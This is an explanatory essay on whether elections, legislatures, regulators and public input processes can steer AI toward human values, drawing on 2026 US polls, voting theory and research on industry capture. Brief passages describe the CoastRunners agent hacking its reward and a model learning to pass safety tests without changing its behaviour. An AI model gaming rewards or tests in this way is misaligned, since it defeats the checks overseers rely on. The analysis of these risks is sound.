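# Whether Democratic Institutions and Public Opinion Can Steer AI Toward Human Values

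## How public preferences could reach an AI system

Democratic steering of artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to use elections, legislatures, regulators and organised public input to make AI systems serve what people value. Its largest tests so far have been in the United States, where several states have passed AI laws and many candidates of both parties ran against AI expansion in the November 2026 midterm elections. These laws and campaigns do not necessarily change how AI systems behave. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, and a voter's wish usually has to pass through several institutions before it affects anything those companies do.

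### The two questions of alignment

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend and value. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides this task into a technical part and a normative part, and the normative part involves politics.

The technical question is how to make a system follow any chosen set of values. This is hard because developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a system can increase it without doing what they intended. Gabriel gives the example of an agent trained to get a high score in the racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

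The usual definition of alignment leaves open the political question of whose values a system should follow, and who chooses them by what procedure, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out. Agreement on an abstract value does not settle the question either. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), John P. Nelson writes that everyone supports fairness in the abstract, but people disagree vehemently about affirmative action. Gabriel looks for fair processes for choosing principles that people of different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, rather than trying to discover the true moral theory and encode it. Elections and legislatures are among such processes, though they have well-known faults.

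Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and let the public add its values afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a quantity, so it fits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total happiness. Rights are harder to build in, because a right forbids certain acts even if they would increase the total. The methods engineers pick today may therefore limit which values the public can choose later. Training a system on records of human conduct does not avoid the problem, since somebody still has to decide whose conduct counts. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) finds that research has nonetheless concentrated on the technical side and somewhat neglected the normative one.

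Public demands also differ in how much agreement they need. Gabriel contrasts a minimalist aim, which is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, with the maximalist aim of aligning it with the best scheme for a whole society. A demand that companies check their systems for dangers is close to the minimalist aim, and people who disagree about abortion or taxes can still agree on it.

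### From a wish to a model's behaviour

A citizen's wish can change an AI model through law only if six things happen. The wish must form, become salient (voters must give it weight against other issues), and reach officials. Officials must then adopt a rule, a developer must comply, and the model must change. The wish that companies test powerful AI before releasing it is a useful example to trace through these steps, because few political wishes have such wide support.

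The American public has clearly formed a preference for stronger oversight of AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, reports that 89 percent support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Eighty percent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 percent said the government has done too little to regulate AI.

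Public support for AI oversight is broad but vague. Verasight asked about third-party review, and Quinnipiac asked about independent standards. A survey of voters in political battlegrounds, covered in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*, concerned a test designed by the government. A respondent can favour all three, but a legislature has to choose, and most people have no settled view to guide it. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the developer Anthropic more to judge whether a model is safe, 56 percent said they did not know enough about the situation to answer. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, caution that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different survey results. Nelson adds that opinions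 about a new technology may shift quickly as people learn about it, while their underlying values stay fairly steady.

Public preferences about AI look weakest in salience, or how important people consider the issue compared with others. Every month Gallup asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the July survey of 1,200 adults, fewer than half a percent named the advancement of computers and technology (Gallup, 2026). By September the share in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series had reached 1 percent, compared with 13 percent for inflation and the cost of living and 30 percent for the government and poor leadership.

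Those figures probably understate AI's weight. Gallup has no separate category for it, and an answer about losing work to AI could easily be counted under unemployment. The question also captures only what comes to mind first. Healthcare drew just 3 percent in September, yet *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists it with the economy and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities in October. An issue can therefore matter to voters even if few name it first. Still, an official who ignores a demand with 89 percent support risks little if those people vote on other issues.

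Voters have difficulty conveying even a prominent wish to officials, because a vote for a candidate covers all of that candidate's positions. It can express a view about AI testing only if the candidates differ on it and the voter knows and believes what they promise. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, based on a poll by AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the same poll found little confidence in either party to manage the technology. A voter who trusts neither party on AI has no obvious way to reward one of them for its AI policy. Polls can also convey preferences to officials, and the Washington Examiner expected its survey to add to the pressure on lawmakers to back new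 rules. Events can add pressure too. By the autumn of 2026, a run of security breaches had put President Trump's hands-off policy under strain, including an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Officials can change what the public asks for when they turn it into policy. On September 29, the day before Quinnipiac published its results, Trump announced an agreement with technology executives. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), the companies accepted voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments of their models, in place of new federal rules. The agreement included part of what Quinnipiac's respondents wanted, but they had backed a requirement, and a company can abandon a promise more easily than it can break a law that carries penalties. Officials who prefer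 voluntary measures can also cite public opinion, since 69 percent of respondents in the same poll agreed that staying ahead of China is important. The poll doesn't show how they would rank that against safety.

If a legislature passes a binding rule, it must specify which systems count as powerful, what counts as release, who does the testing and what happens after a bad result. Each of these choices could let developers comply without doing what the public wanted. A developer might keep a model just below the threshold, use it internally for months before releasing it, or hire an assessor who hopes for repeat business. Several developers already publish safety frameworks that describe how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. A law that only requires publication would let each company decide what counts as passing.

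Testing a model doesn't change it. If the results are bad, the developer can withhold the model, restrict who may use it or retrain it. But retraining may teach the model to pass the test without changing its underlying behaviour, much as the CoastRunners agent learned to score points without finishing the race. The power to block a release therefore matters, because without it a developer could ignore a failed test.

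Each additional step makes a public wish less likely to reach the model. For illustration, if a wish that has already formed had a four-in-five chance of getting through each of the five remaining steps, and the steps were independent, it would reach the model about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). Real steps are not independent. High salience improves the odds at every later stage, because officials, regulators and companies behave differently when they expect people to notice. The order of the steps can also vary. For example, a company may start testing because it expects a law, before any legislature has voted.

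### Asking the public directly

A second route bypasses the legislature. The developer asks members of the public how its model should behave, then changes the model in response. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The organiser sets the question to decide, called the remit, and names the population whose decision it is. A representative group from that population, generally chosen by lot, learns about the subject, deliberates and decides. An experienced outside body often runs the process.

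In 2023, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles for an AI system. It used an edited version of their principles to train a research model, and later used one clause in training a model it deployed.

How much power the public gets this way depends on what the company has promised to do with the answer. Ovadya and colleagues sort the possibilities into levels, which can be applied to the testing of new models:

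| Level | Who holds the power | What it would mean for testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone | Staff choose the tests |
| 1 | The public informs the company | A panel recommends tests, and the company interprets the advice as it likes |
| 2 | The public specifies a decision, subject to amendment or veto | The panel's list takes effect unless the company overrides it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
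| 3 | The public's decision binds | The company must run the listed tests if they are feasible |
| 4 | Binding processes start automatically | Every planned deployment triggers a new panel |
| 5 | The public also governs the process | Democratic bodies decide when and how panels meet |

Anthropic's exercise belongs at about level 1. This route is attractive because the organiser already controls the model, so nobody has to win an election or draft a statute. That control is also a weakness, because at the lower levels the company picks the question, interprets the answer and decides whether to ask again, and voters cannot remove it for choosing badly. Ovadya and colleagues argue that companies still have reasons to hand over power, since they value legitimacy and public processes may cost them less than regulation or lost trust. They also warn against moving up the levels too fast, because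 a binding decision from uninformed or unrepresentative participants can be worse than good advice. Governments can convene citizens' assemblies of the same kind, which combines the two routes.

### Who decides today

AI companies currently decide how their own models should behave. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a model spec, and Anthropic does so in a constitution. Staff at both companies use these documents in training.

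American public institutions can influence AI models only through the companies that make them. Congress and state legislatures can impose duties on those companies. Governors sign or veto state bills, and state attorneys general can sue. Agencies write detailed rules under the statutes and check whether companies obey them. Courts hear claims from people who say a product harmed them, and can strike down rules that exceed a government's powers. In some places, voters also decide ballot measures, including some on data centres, which house the computers that run AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72 percent of respondents said they would oppose a data centre in their community, up from 65 percent in March. Voting against a data centre may slow a company's growth, but voters can't use that vote to specify how the company's models should behave.

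Companies and their critics spend money to influence the same institutions. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must name its donors. Certain nonprofit groups may also campaign, within limits, and generally need not publicly disclose who funds them, so when one gives to a super PAC, the public record may show only the group's name. Companies and other interests also pay lobbyists to persuade legislators and regulators directly, both before and after elections, often about the exact text of a bill. A lobbyist who changes a bill's threshold for a "powerful" system may accomplish more than an advertising campaign.

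The division of power between Washington and the states matters as much as the money. Under preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Companies that operate nationally have a fair argument for preemption, since one rule is easier to follow than fifty. But a federal statute with a weak testing requirement, or none, could override stronger state requirements. Nelson wants the states left free to experiment, and expects some of their experiments to fail. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports that preemption did worse than any other proposal the group tested in a June poll of voters.

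### Four positions

People who have thought about these routes disagree about whether they work and whether they should. Some hold that democracies can and should steer AI, as they came to regulate medicines, cars and air pollution. Others expect organised industry to decide, because companies follow legislation much more closely than most voters do. Many people concerned about catastrophic accidents worry that political routes are too indirect and slow to make AI safe, whichever side wins in the legislature. Some object to majority control itself, because a majority can be mistaken or can impose its values on everyone else through systems that everyone has to use.

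## The case that democracies can and should steer AI

People who want democracies to steer AI start from the fact that people disagree about values. Two thoughtful people with the same facts can differ over whether liberty matters more than equality, or over how much risk the public should bear for a useful product. If an AI system has to act on one view, those who hold the other can fairly ask why they should accept it. Supporters of democratic control think the best available answer is that the view was chosen through a fair procedure.

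### From disagreement to a fair procedure

Gabriel takes this starting point from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "reasonable pluralism" for the fact that people who reason carefully still reach different beliefs about how to live. Gabriel prefers fair processes to a search for the true moral theory partly because he doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Each of the main Western moral theories either has implications that strike people as plainly wrong or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reason, so building it into powerful systems would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore concludes that alignment is a political problem rather than a metaphysical one.

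Better training methods do not remove the disagreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, the developer writes principles in ordinary language and trains the model to follow them. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), argue that neither method gives morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum, in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), reply that this criticism misunderstands the purpose of the methods, which is to put values into a system, whoever chose them. A company's ethicists could write the constitution or a national vote could approve it, and the training would work the same way. On either view, the choice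 of values has to come from something other than the training method.

Written principles still leave choices about how to apply them. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used for training, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. Someone then has to judge how to read them, and many of those judgements show up only in the answers a model gives after release. A public that approved a constitution for AI would also need some way to check how the model applies it.

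In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling criticise the common formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They find it incomplete because it gives too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties at once. For example, an assistant that negotiates a lease can help the landlord at the tenant's expense. They also think the formula is justified in the wrong way, because it neglects the need to justify a system's conduct to the people it affects. In their view, AI should follow whatever principles a fair process produces.

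A fair process need not be an election. Gabriel describes three options, which could work together:

- **Shared principles.** People may endorse the same principle for different religious or philosophical reasons. Human rights are his leading example.
- **Hypothetical choice.** Rawls asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably require AI to be safe and, more tentatively, would want opportunities for human control and limits on the gap between those who gain from AI and those who lose.
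- **Actual choice.** People discuss the options and vote.

Somebody has to interpret what values people share, or what they would choose behind a veil of ignorance. The advantage of a vote is that people actually endorse the result. Gabriel thinks AI systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may need such endorsement.

John P. Nelson, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, is more hopeful about how much people already share. He builds on "public values", the policy scholar Barry Bozeman's term for goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses, even if they disagree about how to reach them. When Bozeman surveyed more than 2,000 US citizens, over 90 percent supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80 percent supported privacy and access to health care. Nelson traces agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to shared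 values, including dismay at fake medicines and adulterated food. These values give legislators a starting point but conflict with one another, and Nelson expects people to settle the conflicts through negotiation and experiment.

### Why the public should have the final say

Supporters give several reasons for making the procedure democratic, and some are stronger than others.

One argument for steering AI democratically is legitimacy. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Democratising AI* as acceptance that a decision-making process was fair and well considered, which people can feel even when they dislike the decision. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is based on coercion. Suppose an AI assistant will not buy meat because its developer thinks eating meat is wrong. A user who can easily shop some other way is no more coerced than a customer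 of a vegan supermarket. But if that assistant becomes the standard way to shop, the developer is restricting what people can eat and needs a justification. A vote that included those people might provide one.

This argument is weaker if people can choose among AI systems with different values, which experts and companies could arrange without a vote. Steingrüber and Baum add that the rules of a vote already contain values, such as equality, that some people reject, and that the principles everyone can accept may not be enough to regulate an AI system. They suggest combining expert judgement with public input and safeguards against monopoly. However, people cannot protect themselves from an AI system that someone else uses, for example in a cyberattack, by choosing a different system for themselves. The case for public rules is therefore stronger for dangers to third parties than for an assistant's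 manners or opinions.

Affected people also know things that experts miss. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts David G. Robinson's study of the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys across the United States. The weight it gave to factors such as age and medical history could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate, but patients and donor families joined it and understood the problem differently. The groups reached a rough consensus after a decade.

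Some advocates of democracy go further and claim that large electorates tend to find the right answer. They rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a choice between a correct and an incorrect option. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. If each has a 60 percent chance, the majority is right about 65 percent of the time with three voters and about 98 percent with 101. If each has a 40 percent chance, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. Real voters are also not independent, since many follow the same news and parties. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also be used to defend a panel of experts, and that it assumes a correct answer exists, which fits awkwardly with a case that began from moral uncertainty. The kidney example supports only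 the weaker claim that affected people have something to contribute.

The people who lead AI development may not know what the public cares about. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI. The public worried about losing control of AI and saw few benefits, while the influential figures emphasised regulation and saw many benefits. The comparison is rough because the influential figures' views were taken from published interviews, and only 31 percent of them worked in industry.

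Elections also help to correct mistakes, because voters can remove officials whose AI policy has failed, a power they lack over a company's executives. The mistakes may be in values as well as competence. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices, so AI should not be tied too closely to present morality. Nelson likewise sees democracy as a process of trial, error and adaptation. But voters usually correct a mistake only after it has hurt someone. Nelson notes that societies brought cars, medicines and plastics under control only after severe harm, and he wants governments to act earlier on AI.

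Democratic control can also limit concentrated power. AI companies face intense competition, and they decide which risks are acceptable for everyone else. Seger and colleagues compare their position to that of BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Limiting this power may be the most robust reason for democratic control, because it can work even if voters are unwise or disagree about moral theory, as long as somebody outside the company can stop a reckless decision. The same reasoning counts against giving any government unchecked control of AI.

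### Democratic control is different from wide access

Companies often say they are "democratising AI" when they mean making it widely available. Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits, and sharing influence over decisions about it. Of these, only sharing influence over decisions is democratic control.

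Wide access and democratic control can conflict. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended letting anyone download the company's image generator by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was also unelected, and it decided to release its model as unilaterally as a rival might decide to withhold one. A public that had the choice might prefer restrictions. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit much from using it, and someone could repurpose it to find new toxins. A government could license a small number of users and still make the resulting medicines available to everyone.

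Some decisions about access are also hard to reverse. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model, the numbers that make up the trained model, only with approved researchers, but the weights leaked within about a week. Voters can replace the officials who permitted a release, but the new officials cannot recall every copy.

### How elections could produce a policy

Even if the public should decide, people may want different policies. The median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black derived in 1948, is the classic account of how an election chooses between them. It applies when voters can arrange the options along a single line and have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each voter has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other,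 then beats every other option in a two-way vote.

Suppose five voters want developers to test powerful models for 0, 3, 6, 9 and 24 months before release, and each votes for whichever of two options is closer to their preference. The median preference is 6 months.

| Rival to 6 months | Votes for 6 months | Votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3 (those who want 6, 9 and 24) | 1 (the voter who wants 3 is indifferent) |
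| 3 months | 3 (6, 9 and 24) | 2 |
| 9 months | 3 (0, 3 and 6) | 2 |
| 24 months | 4 (0, 3, 6 and 9) | 1 |

No other number would beat 6 months in a majority vote. The voters who want 6, 9 and 24 months all prefer 6 to anything shorter, and those who want 0, 3 and 6 all prefer it to anything longer. The average of the five preferences is 8.4 months, but it doesn't determine the winner. If the most cautious voter asked for 240 months instead of 24, the average would rise to 51.6 and 6 would still win.

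In 1957 Anthony Downs developed a related model of parties as teams competing for votes. If one candidate promises no testing, a rival can promise 3 months and win by four votes to one. Another can then beat 3 months by promising 6, but nobody can beat 6. Candidates who want to win will therefore move towards the middle even if they don't care about safety, provided voters know what each one would do.

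### Where the theorem stops

The result can fail even with one question. Some voters might prefer either thorough testing or no testing to a short test, because they think a short test gives false reassurance. Their preferences have two peaks, and if there are enough of these voters, there may be no option that beats all the others.

Adding a second question makes failure much more likely. Suppose a legislature must choose both a testing period and a fine for companies that skip it. Ann wants no testing and no fine, Ben wants 12 months and no fine, and Cara wants 6 months and a fine of $10 million. Each prefers the package closest to their favourite, and a month counts for as much as $1 million. Treating each package as a point on a graph gives these distances:

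| Package | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 6 months, no fine | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Q: 5 months, $1 million | 5.1 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| R: 7 months, $4 million | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.1 |

Package P contains the median answer to each question, but it loses to Q because Ann and Cara prefer Q. Q then loses to R because Ben and Cara prefer R, and R loses to P because Ann and Ben prefer P. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that this instability is typical when majorities vote on several dimensions at once. Real AI bills have many dimensions, including which models they cover, who tests them and who pays for harm, so control of the agenda can matter as much as public opinion.

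Elections for office add a bundling problem because one vote has to cover all of a candidate's positions. Besley and Coate (2008) show in *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives* that competition between candidates may therefore fail to align policy on a particular issue with what citizens want.

For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 voters want mandatory AI testing, which one candidate supports and the other opposes. Only 100 people vote on AI, and they split 80 to 20 for the supporter. The other 900 vote on prices and health care and split 495 to 405 for the opponent, who wins by 515 to 485 even though four in five voters want testing. If 200 people voted on AI and both groups split in the same proportions, the supporter would win by 520 to 480. With these proportions, the supporter wins whenever more than one in seven voters votes on AI.

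The opponent could also protect this lead by promising testing, without losing any votes among the 900. Supporters of democratic control can therefore hope that competition pulls both candidates towards the majority's position even when few people base their vote on the issue. But when opposing testing would lose a candidate only a few votes, the candidate's own convictions, or money from people who oppose testing, may matter more.

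### How supporters would separate AI from other issues

The most direct solution is a ballot measure, which lets people vote on one question without choosing a candidate. Besley and Coate find, with important caveats, that citizens' initiatives can bring policy closer to what citizens want by separating issues. Voters have already used local measures against data centres. However, the United States has no national initiative, and whoever drafts a measure decides which alternatives voters see. In the example with five voters, a measure that offered 24 months of testing or none would lose by four votes to one, even though four of the five want some testing.

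Organised groups can bring an issue into ordinary elections by persuading their members to vote on it and staying active afterwards. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that lasting groups of this kind sustain democracy better than temporary panels chosen by lot. It describes ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers. In 2022 its members disagreed sharply over the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, but they stayed together after long discussions. In 2023 ISAIAH was a core part of a coalition that won a large package of social legislation with a one-vote majority in the state Senate. The essay acknowledges that most such groups do not work this well. ISAIAH also had years to build its coalition, and its members had practical reasons to care about childcare and other social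 programmes.

Supporters also expect voters to care more about AI as more people encounter it at work, in their children's lives or in plans for a nearby data centre. AI may rank low in polls about the country's most important problem because it entered most people's lives so recently. It could affect close elections without overtaking the cost of living as a concern. In the example of 1,000 voters, just over one in seven would be enough, but the opponents of testing would win if they kept the number below that.

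## The case that organised industry will decide

Companies that oppose an AI rule do not need to change the majority's mind if most of the rule's supporters never act on their view. People who expect industry to decide think this is usual. A typical regulation costs a few companies a great deal and helps everyone else a little, so the companies have far more reason to fight over it.

### Why five firms can outweigh 100 million people

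The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that members of a large group usually will not work together to advance a shared interest. Each member enjoys the result whether or not they helped to achieve it, and one member's help makes almost no difference. A self-interested person therefore leaves the work to others, even when the whole group agrees on the goal. Economists call this the collective action problem.

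Suppose a rule on AI testing would cost five firms $100 million each and benefit 100 million people by $10 each. The total benefit of $1 billion would be twice the total cost. Suppose also that a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of defeating the rule by 50 percentage points. Any one of the firms would gain by paying for the whole campaign, because it would expect to save $50 million.

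The rule's supporters could match that campaign for 20 cents each. But one person's 20 cents is a hundred-millionth of the budget. If it raises the chance of success in proportion, the donor can expect to gain about five millionths of a cent. The time needed to read the bill is worth more than that, so most people won't learn what is in it either.

Small groups have a free-rider problem too. Olson expected them to do less than would be best for their members as a whole, with the largest members bearing an unfair share of the cost. But they do act, and he thought this explained why business has so many lobbies. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Large groups mostly organise when they can offer members a separate benefit, as the American Medical Association does with its journals.

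In Olson's account, single industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and social welfare laws, because on broad national questions it faced organised labour and other large groups. He also thought his theory was not very useful for studying religious and philanthropic organisations, whose members may not act for their own benefit. That exception matters for AI because a few wealthy donors worried about catastrophic risk can pay for a campaign that millions of mildly concerned voters would not.

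### What industry wants from regulators

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), listed four things an industry would try to get from the state: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Barriers can be worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit", meaning the industry's. Scholars now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase in the article.

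Stigler tested his idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. States allowed heavier trucks where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, a job trucks could not yet do well. Limits were also higher where farmers owned more trucks and roads were better. Railways' interests therefore helped to predict the limits, but so did road quality and the interests of farmers, who were also organised.

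The theory has more trouble explaining why regulation begins. In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Sam Peltzman points out that industries often resist new regulation and sometimes lose. American companies opposed the labour reforms of the 1930s and the social regulation of the 1970s. Once an agency exists, however, the industry usually has a prominent part in the agency's work, because few others keep paying attention.

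In 1971 Peltzman worked on a White House plan to deregulate railways and trucking. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, blocked it because truckers and their union had frightened members in most districts. As president a few years later, Ford made deregulation a priority, and within five years every item on the 1971 agenda was law. In the meantime inflation had risen, and Congress was spending billions on bankrupt railways. AI companies also benefit from the existing arrangement, in their case an absence of regulation, but a costly accident could make it hard for politicians to defend.

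### Fear of losing investment, or of losing to China

Companies can influence officials without lobbying them. In the 1970s the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments in market economies depend on private firms for jobs and growth. Officials avoid policies that might discourage investment, even when no company has threatened to leave. Scholars call this structural power. Companies whose services people rely on every day have a similar advantage, because politicians expect voters to blame them if a popular product gets worse.

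Officials often fear that regulating AI will weaken their country against its rivals as well as harm its economy. If they believe that a testing requirement would let China overtake American developers, they may reject it before anyone drafts a bill. This fear is particularly useful to companies because it is hard to check. An official can ask how many jobs a data centre provides, but can only guess how much six months of testing would help a foreign rival.

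Structural power therefore depends on what officials and voters believe. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes two campaigns in which companies warned of economic damage. Swiss voters rejected a higher inheritance tax after business groups said it would drive investment away. In Britain, companies that opposed leaving the European Union gave similar warnings before the 2016 referendum, but Leave campaigners dismissed them as "Project Fear" and won.

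### Who knows enough to write the rules

Officials also depend on AI companies for technical knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and in AI many of these work for the dominant companies. A legislator who wants to know whether a test is feasible may have to ask the company that would have to pass it. Universities are only a partial alternative. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. These ties leave officials with fewer independent experts to ask, even though they don't make a researcher wrong.

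Clara Heinrich, in *Beyond formal politics* (2024), describes a broader influence that she calls "epistemic business power". Companies use public communication to shape what officials, experts, journalists and voters regard as a problem and which solutions they consider reasonable. This influence works earlier than lobbying, which usually concerns a policy already under discussion. If most people come to think of AI safety as a matter for engineers, for example, a legislature may never consider giving a public agency the power to block a release.

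Heinrich expects this power to grow with a company's economic importance and the effort it puts into communication. Her case study is the asset manager BlackRock. Much of the money it manages is in index funds, so it cannot easily threaten to sell, and it lobbies less than some earlier financial giants did. She argues that its size still draws attention and makes its public statements seem authoritative. Frontier developers are in a similar position, since the press reports their executives' predictions about AI.

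### What AI policy experts have seen

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), asked AI policy experts how these kinds of influence work in practice. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

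| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it as important | An example the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that cannot afford enough computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
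| Status | 7 | Treating only people who build AI as real experts |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 | Flooding an agency with comments |

The experts worried mainly that industry would get weak rules or none, whereas Stigler had emphasised rules that keep competitors out. Some described companies steering discussion towards technical detail, which a former congressional staffer compared to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Others said companies influence the law by publishing voluntary safety policies, which legislators may treat as the natural starting point.

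Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, so lobbying for a good law does not count. Deciding which outcomes are against the public interest is difficult, since the experts named 14 different goals for regulation. The table shows only how often experts thought a channel was important, and people who study corporate influence may be especially likely to notice it. The ranking of donations may already be out of date, because industry-backed super PACs have become much more prominent since early 2024.

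Later research has added examples but has not settled how much influence companies have. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common narratives were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. The articles covered the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits, so the count is weak evidence about less newsworthy decisions, and it doesn't measure how often the companies got what they wanted.

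There is less support for the common suspicion that companies control agencies by supplying most of the technical evidence. If they did, their written comments on proposed rules should be full of such evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from individual businesses. Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work.

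This weakens the claim that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. They could still have influence elsewhere, since a company that can explain its position in a private meeting has less need to cite sources. Citations are also a poor measure of what only the company knows, such as how its unreleased models behave. The trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so they may be doing the formal legal work for their members.

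### Why business wins some fights and loses others

Any account of business power has to explain why companies sometimes lose badly. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper found an answer by studying the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. He compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which ended up with very different rules. Yet in each country the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against strong political opposition. Differences between the parties in power did not explain the results.

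Most voters had no interest in takeover law, so managers could rely on lobbying and on legislators and journalists deferring to their expertise. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. *Quiet politics*, a review of his book, describes a committee on corporate governance that the Netherlands set up in 1997. A former chief executive chaired it, and trade unions had no seat. It made forty recommendations for a voluntary code, which Dutch companies largely ignored. Self-regulation failed, but the managers kept their defences against takeovers.

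These advantages shrink when the public starts to care. Culpepper (2010) writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". His contrasting case is executive pay, which angered the public in several countries and gave politicians a reason to oppose managers. In Switzerland, the collapse of the airline Swissair in 2001 drew attention to what failed executives had earned. Business groups opposed a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries", but 67.9 percent of voters approved it in 2013, as Morgan and Ibsen report.

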